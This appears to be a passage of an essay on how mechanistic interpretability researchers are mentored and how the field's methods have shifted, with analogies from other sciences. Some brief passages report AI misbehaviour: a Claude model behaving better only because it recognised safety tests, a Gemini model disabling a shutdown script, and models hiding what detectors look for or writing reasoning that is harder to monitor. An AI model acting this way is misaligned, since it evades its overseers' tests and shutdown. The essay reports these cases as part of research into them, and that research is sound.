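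Nanda explains in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* why a few hours of mentoring can help so much. Research taste takes a long time to learn but very little time to use, so he can apply his to several projects at once. He adds that some fellows also benefit from a light-touch manager who reassures them and expects to see progress.

### Eight people in six hours

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he takes on eight new MATS fellows about every six months. He mentors them in pairs, spending an hour and a half a week on each pair. That takes six hours, which he says he can fit into one evening. At eight fellows every six months, he would train 16 people a year, or 48 in three years, close to the 50 he reported in August 2025.

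If two fellows each work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, they put in 960 hours between them. The mentor's 18 hours are less than 2% of the total time spent on the project.

In practice, Nanda has more people than the plan allows. He is "not very good at getting the people to move on", and had about 16 at the time of the interview. Full meetings with all of them would take 12 hours a week, on top of leading a team of about eight at Google DeepMind. The planned six hours also leave out messages between meetings and choosing fellows. For the cohort that began in autumn 2025, he planned to put about 32 people through a five-week trial to fill about eight places, after somebody had assessed every applicant's research task.

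Much of the fellows' work also goes unchecked. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about the code he doesn't read: "I just hope it's not full of bugs." Fellows working in pairs can check each other, but some mistakes will get through. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he discussed a paper he had written with Bilal Chughtai and Lawrence Chan on how small networks learn mathematical operations. Later research suggested that the algorithm they described might be completely wrong. Nanda could not say whether it was, because he had not yet read the rebuttal and was leaving that to Chughtai. This was a sensible way to divide the work when he had nine mentees, but it shows that a mentor with that many people has to give up checking some results himself.

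The system depends on choosing people who already work well alone. Past fellows have told Nanda that he expects independence and can be fairly blunt. The number of people a mentor can take is roughly

people = (mentor's hours per week ÷ hours each project needs) × people per project

A mentor who has six hours and spends 1.5 hours on each two-person project can take eight people. If each project needed three hours, the mentor could take only four. A funder who tried to expand the field quickly by admitting people who needed twice as much help would therefore halve the number each mentor could take.

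Other mentors divide their time differently. According to The Inside View, Evan Hubinger, the first MATS mentor, took on seven people and spent his Fridays on them. For MATS's summer 2026 program, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on a mathematical approach to explaining neural networks, offered each fellow at least an hour a week and often two or three. SPAR, which matches newcomers with mentors for about three months, tells mentors to expect 2 to 10 hours of work a week.

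| Mentor or programme | People at once | Mentor's time per week |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, early MATS | 7 | One day in total |
| Nanda, 2023 | 9 | About 2 hours per project |
| Nanda, 2025 | 8 planned, about 16 in practice | 1.5 hours per pair |
| ARC, 2026 | Not stated | 1 to 3 hours per fellow |
| SPAR | Varies | 2 to 10 hours in total |

These are the hours that mentors choose to give. Nobody seems to have measured how the quality of fellows' work changes as a mentor takes on more fellows, so we don't know how many newcomers the field's experienced researchers can guide at once without loss of quality.

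Multiplying Nanda's eight by the number of senior researchers would almost certainly overestimate how many people the field can train. MATS averaged 1.2 fellows per mentor in summer 2026. Nanda enjoys supervising, but he thinks many researchers do it grudgingly. He told The Inside View that he may just be extroverted enough to chat with nine mentees after work. He also felt that a year of mentoring had prepared him for the larger role he hoped to take in leading DeepMind's interpretability team.

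### Who trained whom

Olah hired Nanda at Anthropic, Nanda mentored Arthur Conmy at MATS in 2023, and Conmy now mentors MATS fellows himself. He meets them as a group for an hour a week, with extra meetings when needed. For summer 2026, MATS said that Conmy would also interview people from Nanda's trial whom Nanda could not take on.

Joseph Bloom, another of Nanda's former fellows, has since mentored at a programme called LASR and published a paper on SAEs there, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said on the podcast Into AI Safety that many fellows go on to mentor at smaller programmes such as SPAR, some before finishing at MATS.

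This lineage shows that people outside the original team can train newcomers, and that a trainee can start training others within two years. That is much faster than in a field where a student first has to finish a doctorate and find a permanent post.

The family tree doesn't establish that the mentors made the difference, because it would look the same if they had taught nothing and were only good at spotting talent. Conmy had already written a paper before Nanda took him on, and Nanda told The Inside View that he had nothing to do with it. Well-known mentors can also choose from the strongest applicants, and most of the roughly 60 fellows Nanda has chosen wouldn't be included in such a tree.

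A family tree of mentors and students also leaves out colleagues. The paper by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda grew out of a puzzle Nanda raised at a party. Two guests suggested which branch of mathematics might solve it, and one later sent him a first draft of the algorithm.

Nanda's trial could provide better evidence. He picks fellows largely on the quality of their projects in its final two weeks, so one could compare the people ranked seventh and eighth, who just got in, with those ranked ninth and tenth, who just missed out. Over ten cohorts, that would give 20 people on each side, with similar ability but different amounts of mentoring. Some of those who narrowly miss out get mentoring anyway, which would shrink that difference. In summer 2025, five people who did only the trial found other MATS mentors.

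### What employers told MATS

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI labs, non-profits, companies, think tanks and governments. Most of the interviews were about technical AI safety in general.

The main finding was that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise others. Money alone did not solve this, because each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality suffers, and an organisation that hires too quickly may overwhelm its senior researchers. Organisations therefore look for people who need hardly any supervision, can set their own research agenda and will contribute immediately. Many talented juniors cannot get hired because nobody has time to train them to that level.

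This caution also leads organisations to choose people based more on direct experience of working with them, or on a recommendation from someone whose standards they know, than on interviews, credentials or even papers. One interviewee dismissed ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A well-known mentor therefore gives a newcomer better judgment and also a reference that employers believe, which someone who learned just as much alone would lack.

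Some interviewees found three-month fellowships too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision, and wanted to watch candidates for longer. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let the same number of supervisors assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

More mentoring at MATS would not help with every shortage the interviewees described. The leading labs also need senior software engineers to build safety methods into products, and they mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ.

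The report has no figures for how many juniors a senior researcher can supervise or how many of the 23 people held each view. MATS calls it a synthesis of "interview impressions", and one member of staff did all the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. MATS also has an interest in the result, because it runs a mentoring programme and ended the report by asking for donations. However, the report includes the complaint that three-month fellowships are too short, which MATS would probably have left out if it only wanted to advertise them.

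### How the answers had changed since 2024

MATS had carried out a similar exercise in the winter and spring of 2024, using 31 anonymous interviews to sort researchers into three types. Connectors link theory with experiments and come up with new lines of research. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Amplifiers know enough to follow the research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

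In 2024, the leading labs mainly wanted experienced Iterators to work through a backlog of experiments. Organisations with about 10 to 30 staff put Amplifiers first. Hardly any organisations wanted more Connectors, since most small ones had formed around one founder's ideas and needed people to test those ideas.

Iterators were still in demand in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. MATS also suggested that the field might gain more from training people who set agendas than from adding staff to existing agendas, even though employers mostly wanted staff. A reader of the 2024 report had explained this mismatch by saying that asking organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

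The types do not correspond neatly to project researchers, independent researchers and agenda-setters. For example, the 2024 report uses Olah to illustrate the Iterator type, although he started the line of research that much of the field has followed.

The two reports also differ on how scarce senior people are. MATS began the earlier interviews partly to test the common claim that a lack of research leaders was holding AI safety back. It found the claim only partly true, mostly for medium-sized organisations, and even there the ability to manage people often mattered more than brilliant ideas. By the end of 2025, senior researchers who could supervise had become a major bottleneck. The shortage may have got worse as more juniors arrived, or the reports may differ because MATS interviewed different people, and neither report counted how many people gave each answer. When a reader asked in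 the comments how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked.

In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team said that managers were its most important hires and that a lack of management was likely to limit its growth.

### Reasons to doubt that mentors are so scarce

Kidd told Haimes that mentorship is still the main bottleneck in AI safety, but he also said that 275 people had applied to mentor in a summer cohort, apparently 2026's, and that MATS had to turn down about 80% of them. (That would leave about 55 mentors, but MATS announced 100 for that summer, so one of the figures probably counts something different.) He thought at least 100 of those rejected, and perhaps 150, were good enough to mentor, and he had passed their names to other programmes.

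Both statements can be true if they refer to different jobs. Meeting a fellow for an hour a week over three months is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for several years. Many people can probably help a newcomer finish a project, but far fewer can train one to be an independent researcher, which is what employers want. If so, the field has spare mentors for helping newcomers finish projects. MATS may be limited more by money, staff, space and its standards. It now runs three fellowships a year instead of two to expand capacity.

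Kidd said that MATS picks the best people rather than those it could help most, because it wants fellows who will soon be able to lead research and support others. This is a reasonable way to increase the number of mentors later, but it makes the experience of MATS fellows a poor guide to how much mentoring an average recruit would need.

Good mentors don't have to be senior. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that someone who joined his team six months ago can often mentor a newcomer well and is much more likely to have time. He thinks the most famous doctoral supervisors are often the worst, because they are busy and being a good researcher doesn't make someone patient or interested in developing other people. He advises prospective students to ask a supervisor's current students how much time they get. A programme that recruits only the most eminent researchers as mentors will therefore miss some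 of the best teachers.

Other people can also take over parts of a mentor's job, and managers with general experience are easier to hire than researchers with good taste. If MATS's research managers could save a mentor half an hour (a guess) of each 90-minute meeting, Nanda could mentor six pairs in his six hours instead of four, or 12 people instead of eight.

Peers can help too. In one large group of MATS mentors, the fellows on some projects meet every day without a mentor. Nanda's trial relies even more on peers, since he is the only mentor for more than 30 participants. He describes it as unstructured and says it works very well for some people and poorly for others. The typical participant still rated it as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Kidd guessed that for people who spend three months in a research hub such as Berkeley, the other fellows are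 probably as valuable as everything else there. People in these places also hear things that nobody publishes, such as what researchers honestly think of each other's work.

Some newcomers get a long way without personal contact with a mentor. Nanda once recorded himself talking through a difficult paper for three hours, with almost no preparation. Several people told him they hadn't understood the paper from reading it, but the video made it clear. It had about 5,000 views by the time he described it to The Inside View, far more than the number of people he could mentor. Some newcomers also do well enough alone on his application task to win a place. But self-taught researchers who succeed are easier to find than those who gave up, so these examples don't show how often teaching oneself works.

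A few of the larger organisations that MATS interviewed clearly had room for more people, but internal headcount rules kept them from hiring. Their executives could change those rules quickly. A grant to train more mentors would make no difference there, because mentors are not what limits hiring.

### When a mentor is wrong

Mentoring can also do harm. Christian Szegedy has complained that respected mentors led him astray. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah describes doctoral students who bend their interests to suit an adviser. They end up with ideas "optimized for compromise rather than quality" and miss the chance to develop their own taste. He recommends that they either move to a group that shares their interests or adopt their current group's interests for a while and try to exercise good taste within them.

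Olah also suspected that many doctoral students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start, though others would thrive. A mentor's advice therefore probably helps beginners most, and a researcher who still follows it after several projects may be learning less than one who sometimes ignores it.

A mentor with many fellows can also lead all of them in the same wrong direction. If a mentor with 16 fellows follows a fad, as Nanda says he did with some of his SAE research, eight projects may suffer. Kidd told Haimes that he began to worry about this when MATS grew to 30 participants, because he had been choosing mentors largely from people whose writing had influenced him. MATS now asks about 30 advisers to review mentor applications and deliberately includes some less popular research directions.

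MATS could find out how much mentoring people need by varying the amount. It could randomly assign half of a cohort of 120 to 90-minute weekly meetings and the other half to 45-minute ones, then compare the projects that people in each group did next without a mentor. Fellows who share a project would have to be in the same group, so the study would need several cohorts. If 45 minutes turned out to be nearly as good, the same mentors could take on almost twice as many people.

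## Does early expertise keep its value when the methods change?

The case for training people early depends on what they learn still being useful years later. That is harder to count on in mechanistic interpretability, because researchers have changed their main methods every couple of years.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Olah's team starts publishing circuits it found by hand in an image model |
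| 2021 | Anthropic's team turns to language models |
| 2022 | Researchers trace a large circuit by hand in a small language model |
| 2023 | Groups at Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture introduce SAEs |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind's team lowers the priority of SAE research |
| December 2025 | DeepMind's team gives up complete reverse engineering as its goal |
| December 2026 | Anthropic's team describes a similar change |

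### The rise of sparse autoencoders

Tracing circuits by hand was slow. The 2022 circuit showed how a small model picks the right name in sentences like the one about Lisa, Max and the flower. It contained more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, and left out the layers of neurons. Nanda later wrote that researchers who found such a circuit rarely had an obvious next step, because its parts often had no clear meaning of their own.

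Anthropic's team was concentrating on superposition by May 2023, when it published *Interpretability Dreams*. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to offer a way to separate the overlapping features, and other groups soon adopted them. In April 2024, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's team were to make SAEs work on larger models and to study SAEs themselves.

### The comparison with probes

DeepMind's team then tested SAEs on detecting prompts from users who want help with something harmful, a task where it expected them to do well. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in a layer's activations, so it may learn accidental quirks of its training prompts. A detector that uses only a few SAE latents should work better on unfamiliar prompts if each latent stands for a real concept.

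Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of kinds that were not in the training set. Some contained a harmful request hidden inside a role-play. Others quoted a dangerous request but only asked for synonyms of its key words, which is harmless. The score was the probability that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

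The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector using only the best latent could not fit the training data. One using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also lost relevant information. On unfamiliar prompts, a probe that used an SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower than one that used the original activations.

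The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the training data. One latent separated the two sets of prompts by responding to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on a wide range of datasets. They had wanted SAEs to win, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they recalled being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong enough simple method to compare with.

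Smith and colleagues didn't think any single failure was strong evidence against SAEs, since SAEs might suit other tasks. But they thought that if SAEs were a great advance, tasks where they beat simpler methods should have been easier to find. The team lowered the priority of SAE research and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

### The pragmatic turn and its critics

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended this lesson to all of the team's research. The team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would now test its ideas on "proxy tasks", which researchers can measure on today's models and which should indicate progress on a real safety problem. It would try simple methods first, and aimed to drop a direction if it showed no promise within two weeks.

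Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour in safety tests had fallen to 0%, but only because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, despite the extensive research on them.

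Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared full understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing instead of guessing from a few printed values. He also expected deep understanding to be more useful for future AI systems that differ greatly from today's.

Gao argued that reverse engineering was making progress. The 2022 circuit involved more than 1,500 channels, since each of its attention heads had 64. OpenAI could now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, it did this by training new models to be easier to interpret, and nobody yet knew whether the method would work on existing models.

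One reader replied that complete understanding was unattainable because a large model contains too much detail for anyone to hold in mind. Another thought complete understanding was worth pursuing because simpler methods may stop working when developers rely on them. For example, if developers train a model not to set off a detector, the model may learn to hide what the detector is meant to detect.

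Others objected to the pragmatic approach itself. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat methods that need fewer resources on benchmarks, the winning research will survive even if it explains nothing. DeepMind's team agreed that some people should keep following their curiosity, but thought too many were already doing so.

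This disagreement affects how much early training is worth. Someone who has spent five years reverse-engineering circuits has a large advantage if Gao is right, and a smaller one if the most useful method is computing a direction, which a newcomer can do in an afternoon.

### Old methods return

Some skills that seemed to be losing value in 2025 look more useful again. DeepMind's team had been impressed by how much it could learn from the reasoning a model writes out. When a Gemini model disabled a script that would have shut it down, researchers read its reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused the model. They confirmed this by rewording the prompt, without looking inside the model.

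A year later, Lindsey gave the decline of such methods as one reason Anthropic needs interpretability. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this continues, people who can work with activations will be in greater demand.

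Researchers at Goodfire have returned to an even older method, interpreting individual neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata argued that the field had misread its most famous evidence for superposition, including the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Almost no neurons were easy to interpret in the last layer of the image model that he and Olah's team had studied, but he found that 99–100% of them were with ordinary improvements to the network's design. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extended the argument to language models. They found that people could describe neurons concisely and predict when they would be active.

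If Goodfire is right, researchers can study neurons directly, as they did in 2020, and many spent years on SAEs partly because of a misunderstanding. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review found both praise and scepticism of the claim among researchers.

SAEs aren't obsolete either. AxBench, a paper from a group at Stanford, showed that simple methods steer models better than SAEs do. A 2026 paper argued in response that SAEs can do better. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) describes how the Stanford students' adviser then responded with a rap song that mocked both sides.

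### What lost value and what carried over

Knowledge of how to operate one tool seems to lose value fastest. Early SAE researchers had to learn to set the penalty on active latents and to stop latents from becoming permanently inactive. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, says open-source SAEs now normally use Batch Top-K. This design keeps only the strongest latents instead of penalising active ones, so researchers no longer need to know how to tune the penalty.

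Some beliefs about methods also turned out to be wrong. DeepMind's team used to think that studying a model's internals was inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. It now thinks that rigour comes mainly from trying to disprove one's own explanation.

General techniques have lasted longer than some of the research they were used for. Of the four that Nanda told newcomers to learn in September 2025, all but sparse autoencoders were already in use in 2020. He now considers hand-tracing circuits a past fad, along with explaining toy models trained on mathematical tasks, which he had worked on himself. But he still thinks activation patching is useful, and researchers developed much of their skill with it by tracing circuits.

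Knowledge of transformers has also remained useful. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to read the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It averages measurements of how a small change at one layer affects later layers. Somebody who already knew how information passes between layers could probably learn to use it quickly.

Experimental scepticism may carry over best. DeepMind's team says that designing a good activation patching experiment is not very different from making a precise edit to a prompt, because both require the researcher to consider what else could explain the result. The researchers who investigated the Gemini model used this skill without touching its activations. The team has an obvious interest in believing that its skills are still valuable, but this example supports its claim.

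The share of a person's skill that is general therefore matters a great deal to a funder. Suppose that general skill, a share s of the total, lasts indefinitely, and that knowledge of particular tools loses half its value every h years. After t years a trained person would retain

s + (1 − s) × (½)^(t/h)

of their original skill. If h is 18 months, someone who trained three years early would keep 70% of it when s is 0.6, but only 40% when s is 0.2. Nobody has measured s or h, and this formula leaves out anything the person learned in those three years.

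### Researchers from other fields

Nanda's warning that taste often transfers badly between fields seems to conflict with the careers of some successful newcomers. Jack Lindsey trained as a neuroscientist, and by December 2025 he led a team of five at Anthropic. DeepMind's team considered his team unusually successful at exploratory research, partly because of its great taste. Max Tegmark, who first became known as a cosmologist, was a co-author of the study by Kantamneni and Engels.

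These careers don't disprove the warning. Neuroscientists already study what a network's activity represents, so Lindsey's new work was fairly close to his old work. Tegmark had been working on AI for years by 2025. People from other fields who did badly are much harder to find than those who succeeded, and nobody seems to have compared how quickly physicists, neuroscientists and computer scientists become productive in interpretability.

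People from natural language processing (NLP) probably had the least to relearn. Probes were common in their field before Olah's colleagues turned to language models, and probes beat SAEs in 2025. Nanda, who started out in the newer community, told 80,000 Hours that summer that he had become "a big convert to probes". An NLP researcher who ignored SAEs would have missed some discoveries but might have seen the value of probes sooner.

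### Why so many people worked on SAEs

Nanda may have helped to create the SAE fad that he now criticises. Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the popularity of SAEs to Nanda's charisma and the number of enthusiastic young people he was mentoring. A longtime sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argued that the approach had been dominant for years and that the community should reflect on its "genius worship culture" around Olah. If both are right, a few prominent people strongly influenced what everyone else worked on.

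Early results must also have attracted people, because the first SAE papers came out in 2023, before the enthusiasm peaked. In May 2024 Anthropic used an SAE to make Golden Gate Claude, which anyone could talk to. In *On the practical applications of AI interpretability*, Nick Jiang recalled that there was great excitement after Anthropic's SAE paper that month, though the excitement later died down. Ready-made SAEs can't have started the trend, but they probably kept people working on the subject by sparing them from having to train their own.

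The way researchers measured progress made the fad worse. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues presented a design that rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. A newcomer could aim for a similar improvement and know within days whether it had worked. But nobody knew how accurate an SAE had to be before it was useful, and DeepMind's team later called its reliance on this measure in 2024 one of its "significant tactical errors".

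A few influential mentors can therefore spread the same mistake, but in this case they also helped correct it. Kantamneni and Engels did their study as Nanda's MATS fellows, and he was a co-author. Seven of the eight people who wrote the gated SAE paper were also among the eight who reported DeepMind's negative results. But the correction took more than a year, during which many newcomers learned to improve SAEs.

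### Two views of early experience

The field's history supports the conclusion that fast change reduces the advantage of people who entered early. In late 2025, DeepMind's team thought it was much easier to make a large impact by studying how models reason than by studying SAEs, because so few people had tried. Experienced researchers had only a short head start there. That summer, Nanda's fellows, most of them new to the field, produced good work on such subjects within months. A funder who waited until 2025 would have avoided paying people to learn SAE designs that are now out of date.

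Early entrants may also have better judgment because they have seen promising methods fail. The researchers who spent 2024 on SAEs now insist on comparing every new method with a simple one. A newcomer can learn that rule quickly, but may not apply it to a method they are excited about until they have been wrong themselves. Nanda supervised the fellows who did so well in 2025, so their success may be partly due to what he learned from his earlier mistakes.

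People can also learn this without failing first. DeepMind's team thanked several people who had argued for practical tests before it did, and the critic of "genius worship" thought the team's change of direction was entirely foreseeable. Some people also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Cammarata's return to neurons could reflect insight gained from remembering what the field gave up, or simply a preference for the methods he knows best.

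The argument over neurons is still unsettled, so it could help separate these possibilities. Before the next round of results, organisers could ask people who entered the field in 2020, 2023 and 2026 to predict whether detectors built from neurons will match linear probes on unfamiliar harmful prompts. If the earliest entrants made better predictions on this and a few dozen similar questions, that would be evidence that their years in the field had improved their judgment.

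## What happened in other sciences when skill was scarce or money came suddenly?

Mechanistic interpretability has never had a sudden, large increase in funding, and hardly anyone has worked in it for more than six years. Older sciences have had both shortages of skill and sudden increases in funding, and sociologists and economists have studied the effects. None of these cases closely matches the field, but some provide evidence that interpretability lacks, such as what happened to students who lost their teachers for reasons unrelated to the students' ability.

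### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got one to work above about half that pressure. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows several British laboratories' attempts to build the laser. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven laboratories that had built it or were trying to, by asking each one for the names of others. A questionnaire sent to every physics department in the country revealed no more. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

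Building the laser was a small project by the standards of physics. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and somebody who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. About 13 new papers citing the original article appeared every three months. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

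The missing knowledge often sounds trivial in hindsight. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins said that someone working from a circuit diagram naturally puts the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode is then too long, so its electrical properties are wrong and the laser doesn't work. Anyone who had visited another laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

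Another laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it could not do. A second British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American group had used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that a conversation between the British groups could have saved about six months and £2,000.

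One reason the groups had not talked was that they saw each other as rivals. Nobody refused visitors outright, but some scientists answered questions without volunteering anything. One told Collins that he gave "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Experts also had little time. The government laboratory that had helped most of the others became harder to reach as enquiries piled up. One of the laser's inventors said his own development work stopped for a year because so many people wanted him to give talks.

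Collins admitted that the case was unusually suitable for his argument. The technique was too new for anyone to have learned it as a student, and the researchers who published the early papers mostly wanted to establish that they had got there first. By the time he wrote, a much more detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to build the laser from it, although the lab began by telephoning the authors. The study therefore shows that nobody had written adequate instructions in the first few years, but not that it was impossible to write them.

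### Copying the atomic bomb

In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie reports a study of nuclear weapons design that he and Graham Spinardi first published in 1995. They interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, designers had programs with up to a million lines of code, but they still used their own judgment to decide which of a program's approximations to trust. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of everything a designer needed to know, but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

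The interviewees said that a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One estimated that the United States had about 50 good designers, and another put the number at about 70. The American nuclear arsenal therefore depended on about as many people as Anthropic's team counted in all of interpretability in April 2024.

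The designers had reason to exaggerate how much their work depended on judgment. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and that dependence strengthened the case for continuing to test. However, the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgment mattered.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how long other countries took to build their first atomic bomb. If written instructions were enough, a country that had them should have built one faster than the Americans did.

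| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Personal contact with an earlier team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | There was none |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No |

The Soviet team decided to copy the American bomb from a detailed description by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for Moscow at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. They still took longer than the original project. When the team's leader asked for 70 people to staff his design laboratory, an official wondered why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number because his staff had to repeat the American calculations and experiments.

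Good scientists and engineers can apparently re-create a tacit skill without a mentor, though, if they have several years and a very large staff. More than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them helped write a manual from memory when they got home. Yet the table shows that Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had nobody with such experience. France and China also managed without it, and the first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked.

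The number of years each country took is only a rough measure of how hard the design work was, because each also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, and some tried harder than others. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, did not have to produce its own material because it could draw on the national supply. It opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents but few people who had ever designed a bomb. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and it had no success until 1955. The failures were partly due to ambition, though, because its staff had chosen to try something new.

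From the mid-1970s, Iraq tried to develop a nuclear bomb by buying computers, software and specialised machinery abroad and thoroughly searching the published literature. It still had no bomb in 1991, partly because a shortage of skilled people held back both its weapon design and its production of uranium. Israel had also bombed the reactor that Iraq may have been counting on for plutonium.

### Star scientists and biotechnology companies

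In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a way to transfer a gene from one organism to another. At first, people learned the technique mainly by joining a laboratory that already used it. In *Intellectual Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises*, a 1994 working paper that led to a 1998 journal article, Zucker, Darby and Brewer asked whether these people determined where the biotechnology industry grew.

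Zucker and her colleagues identified 337 "star" scientists around the world. NBER's *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology* defines a star as someone who had reported more than 40 gene sequences by 1990 or had written at least 20 articles reporting gene sequences. They used the addresses on 4,315 articles to work out where each star was in each year, then counted the biotechnology businesses that started in each of 183 US regions between 1976 and 1989.

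More businesses started where more star scientists were publishing, even after Zucker and colleagues allowed for the quality of local universities. Regions with many venture capital firms also had more new businesses, but the relationship turned negative once the analysis included the scientists. Zucker and colleagues did not know why. They suggested that firms in those regions might have been fewer but larger, or that the result was a statistical quirk. The result suggests that having investors nearby was no substitute for having the scientists, but capital may still have mattered, since investors can send money across the country.

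The advantage faded after 1985, when the number of stars in a region had almost no effect on how many businesses started there. By the end of the decade, the technique was so routine that finding a gene sequence was no longer enough for a doctorate at a major university. The skill had therefore spread from a few laboratories to ordinary graduate training in about 15 years, which is much more encouraging for funders who can wait that long than for those who need results sooner.

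Training people may also have slowed the creation of companies. In some analyses, regions where the stars had more active collaborators had fewer new businesses than other regions with the same number of stars. The researchers suggested that teaching collaborators took time the stars could have spent on companies. The result varied between analyses, so it is only weak evidence.

The study has other weaknesses. The researchers chose the stars with hindsight, from work published up to 1990, and a promising local industry could have attracted the scientists. The stars active by 1980 did predict the businesses founded after that, which reduces the second problem. But the study measured the founding of companies, and a funder of interpretability would care more about good research.

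### When the professors disappeared

We can't tell from Nanda's trainees how much a mentor helps, because he selected them. German doctoral students offer a better test, because some of them lost good teachers when the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors in 1933. Within two years, German universities had lost 18.3% of their mathematics professors, including John von Neumann and Richard Courant. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some other departments lost none.

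Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, compared what happened to doctoral students in these departments. He had data on everybody who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938, and he could follow their careers to the end. He measured the quality of a department by how often other mathematicians cited its professors. Improving it by one standard deviation, roughly the typical difference between departments, had these effects on a student:

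- The chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal rose by 13 percentage points.
- The chance of eventually becoming a full professor rose by 10 percentage points.
- Lifetime citations rose by 6.3, when the average student received about 11.

These are large effects for such a selective group. Times Higher Education reported that students whose supervisors had been highly cited suffered most.

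Waldinger got a very different result for established scientists in *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009), which studied physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts in Germany. Losing good colleagues from their own department had no measurable effect on how much they published. Losing a co-author of average quality, wherever that person worked, reduced output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, but only if the two had written something together in the previous four years. Waldinger left mathematicians out of the co-author analysis because too few of them wrote papers together.

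A later version of *Peer Effects in Science* suggests in its abstract that young researchers depend on their department because they do not yet belong to a network outside it. If the same is true of interpretability, a beginner needs good researchers nearby, while an experienced researcher moving in from NLP mostly needs one or two collaborators, who could be in another city.

Waldinger's study of dismissed professors is probably the best evidence in any field that senior researchers help their students and don't just attract talented ones. It doesn't show how they help, because students who lost a professor lost ideas, criticism, contacts and a valuable reference all at once. Waldinger also measured how good the professors were but not how many hours they spent with each student, so his results don't show how many students a professor could take on before the benefit shrank.

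### When the money comes first

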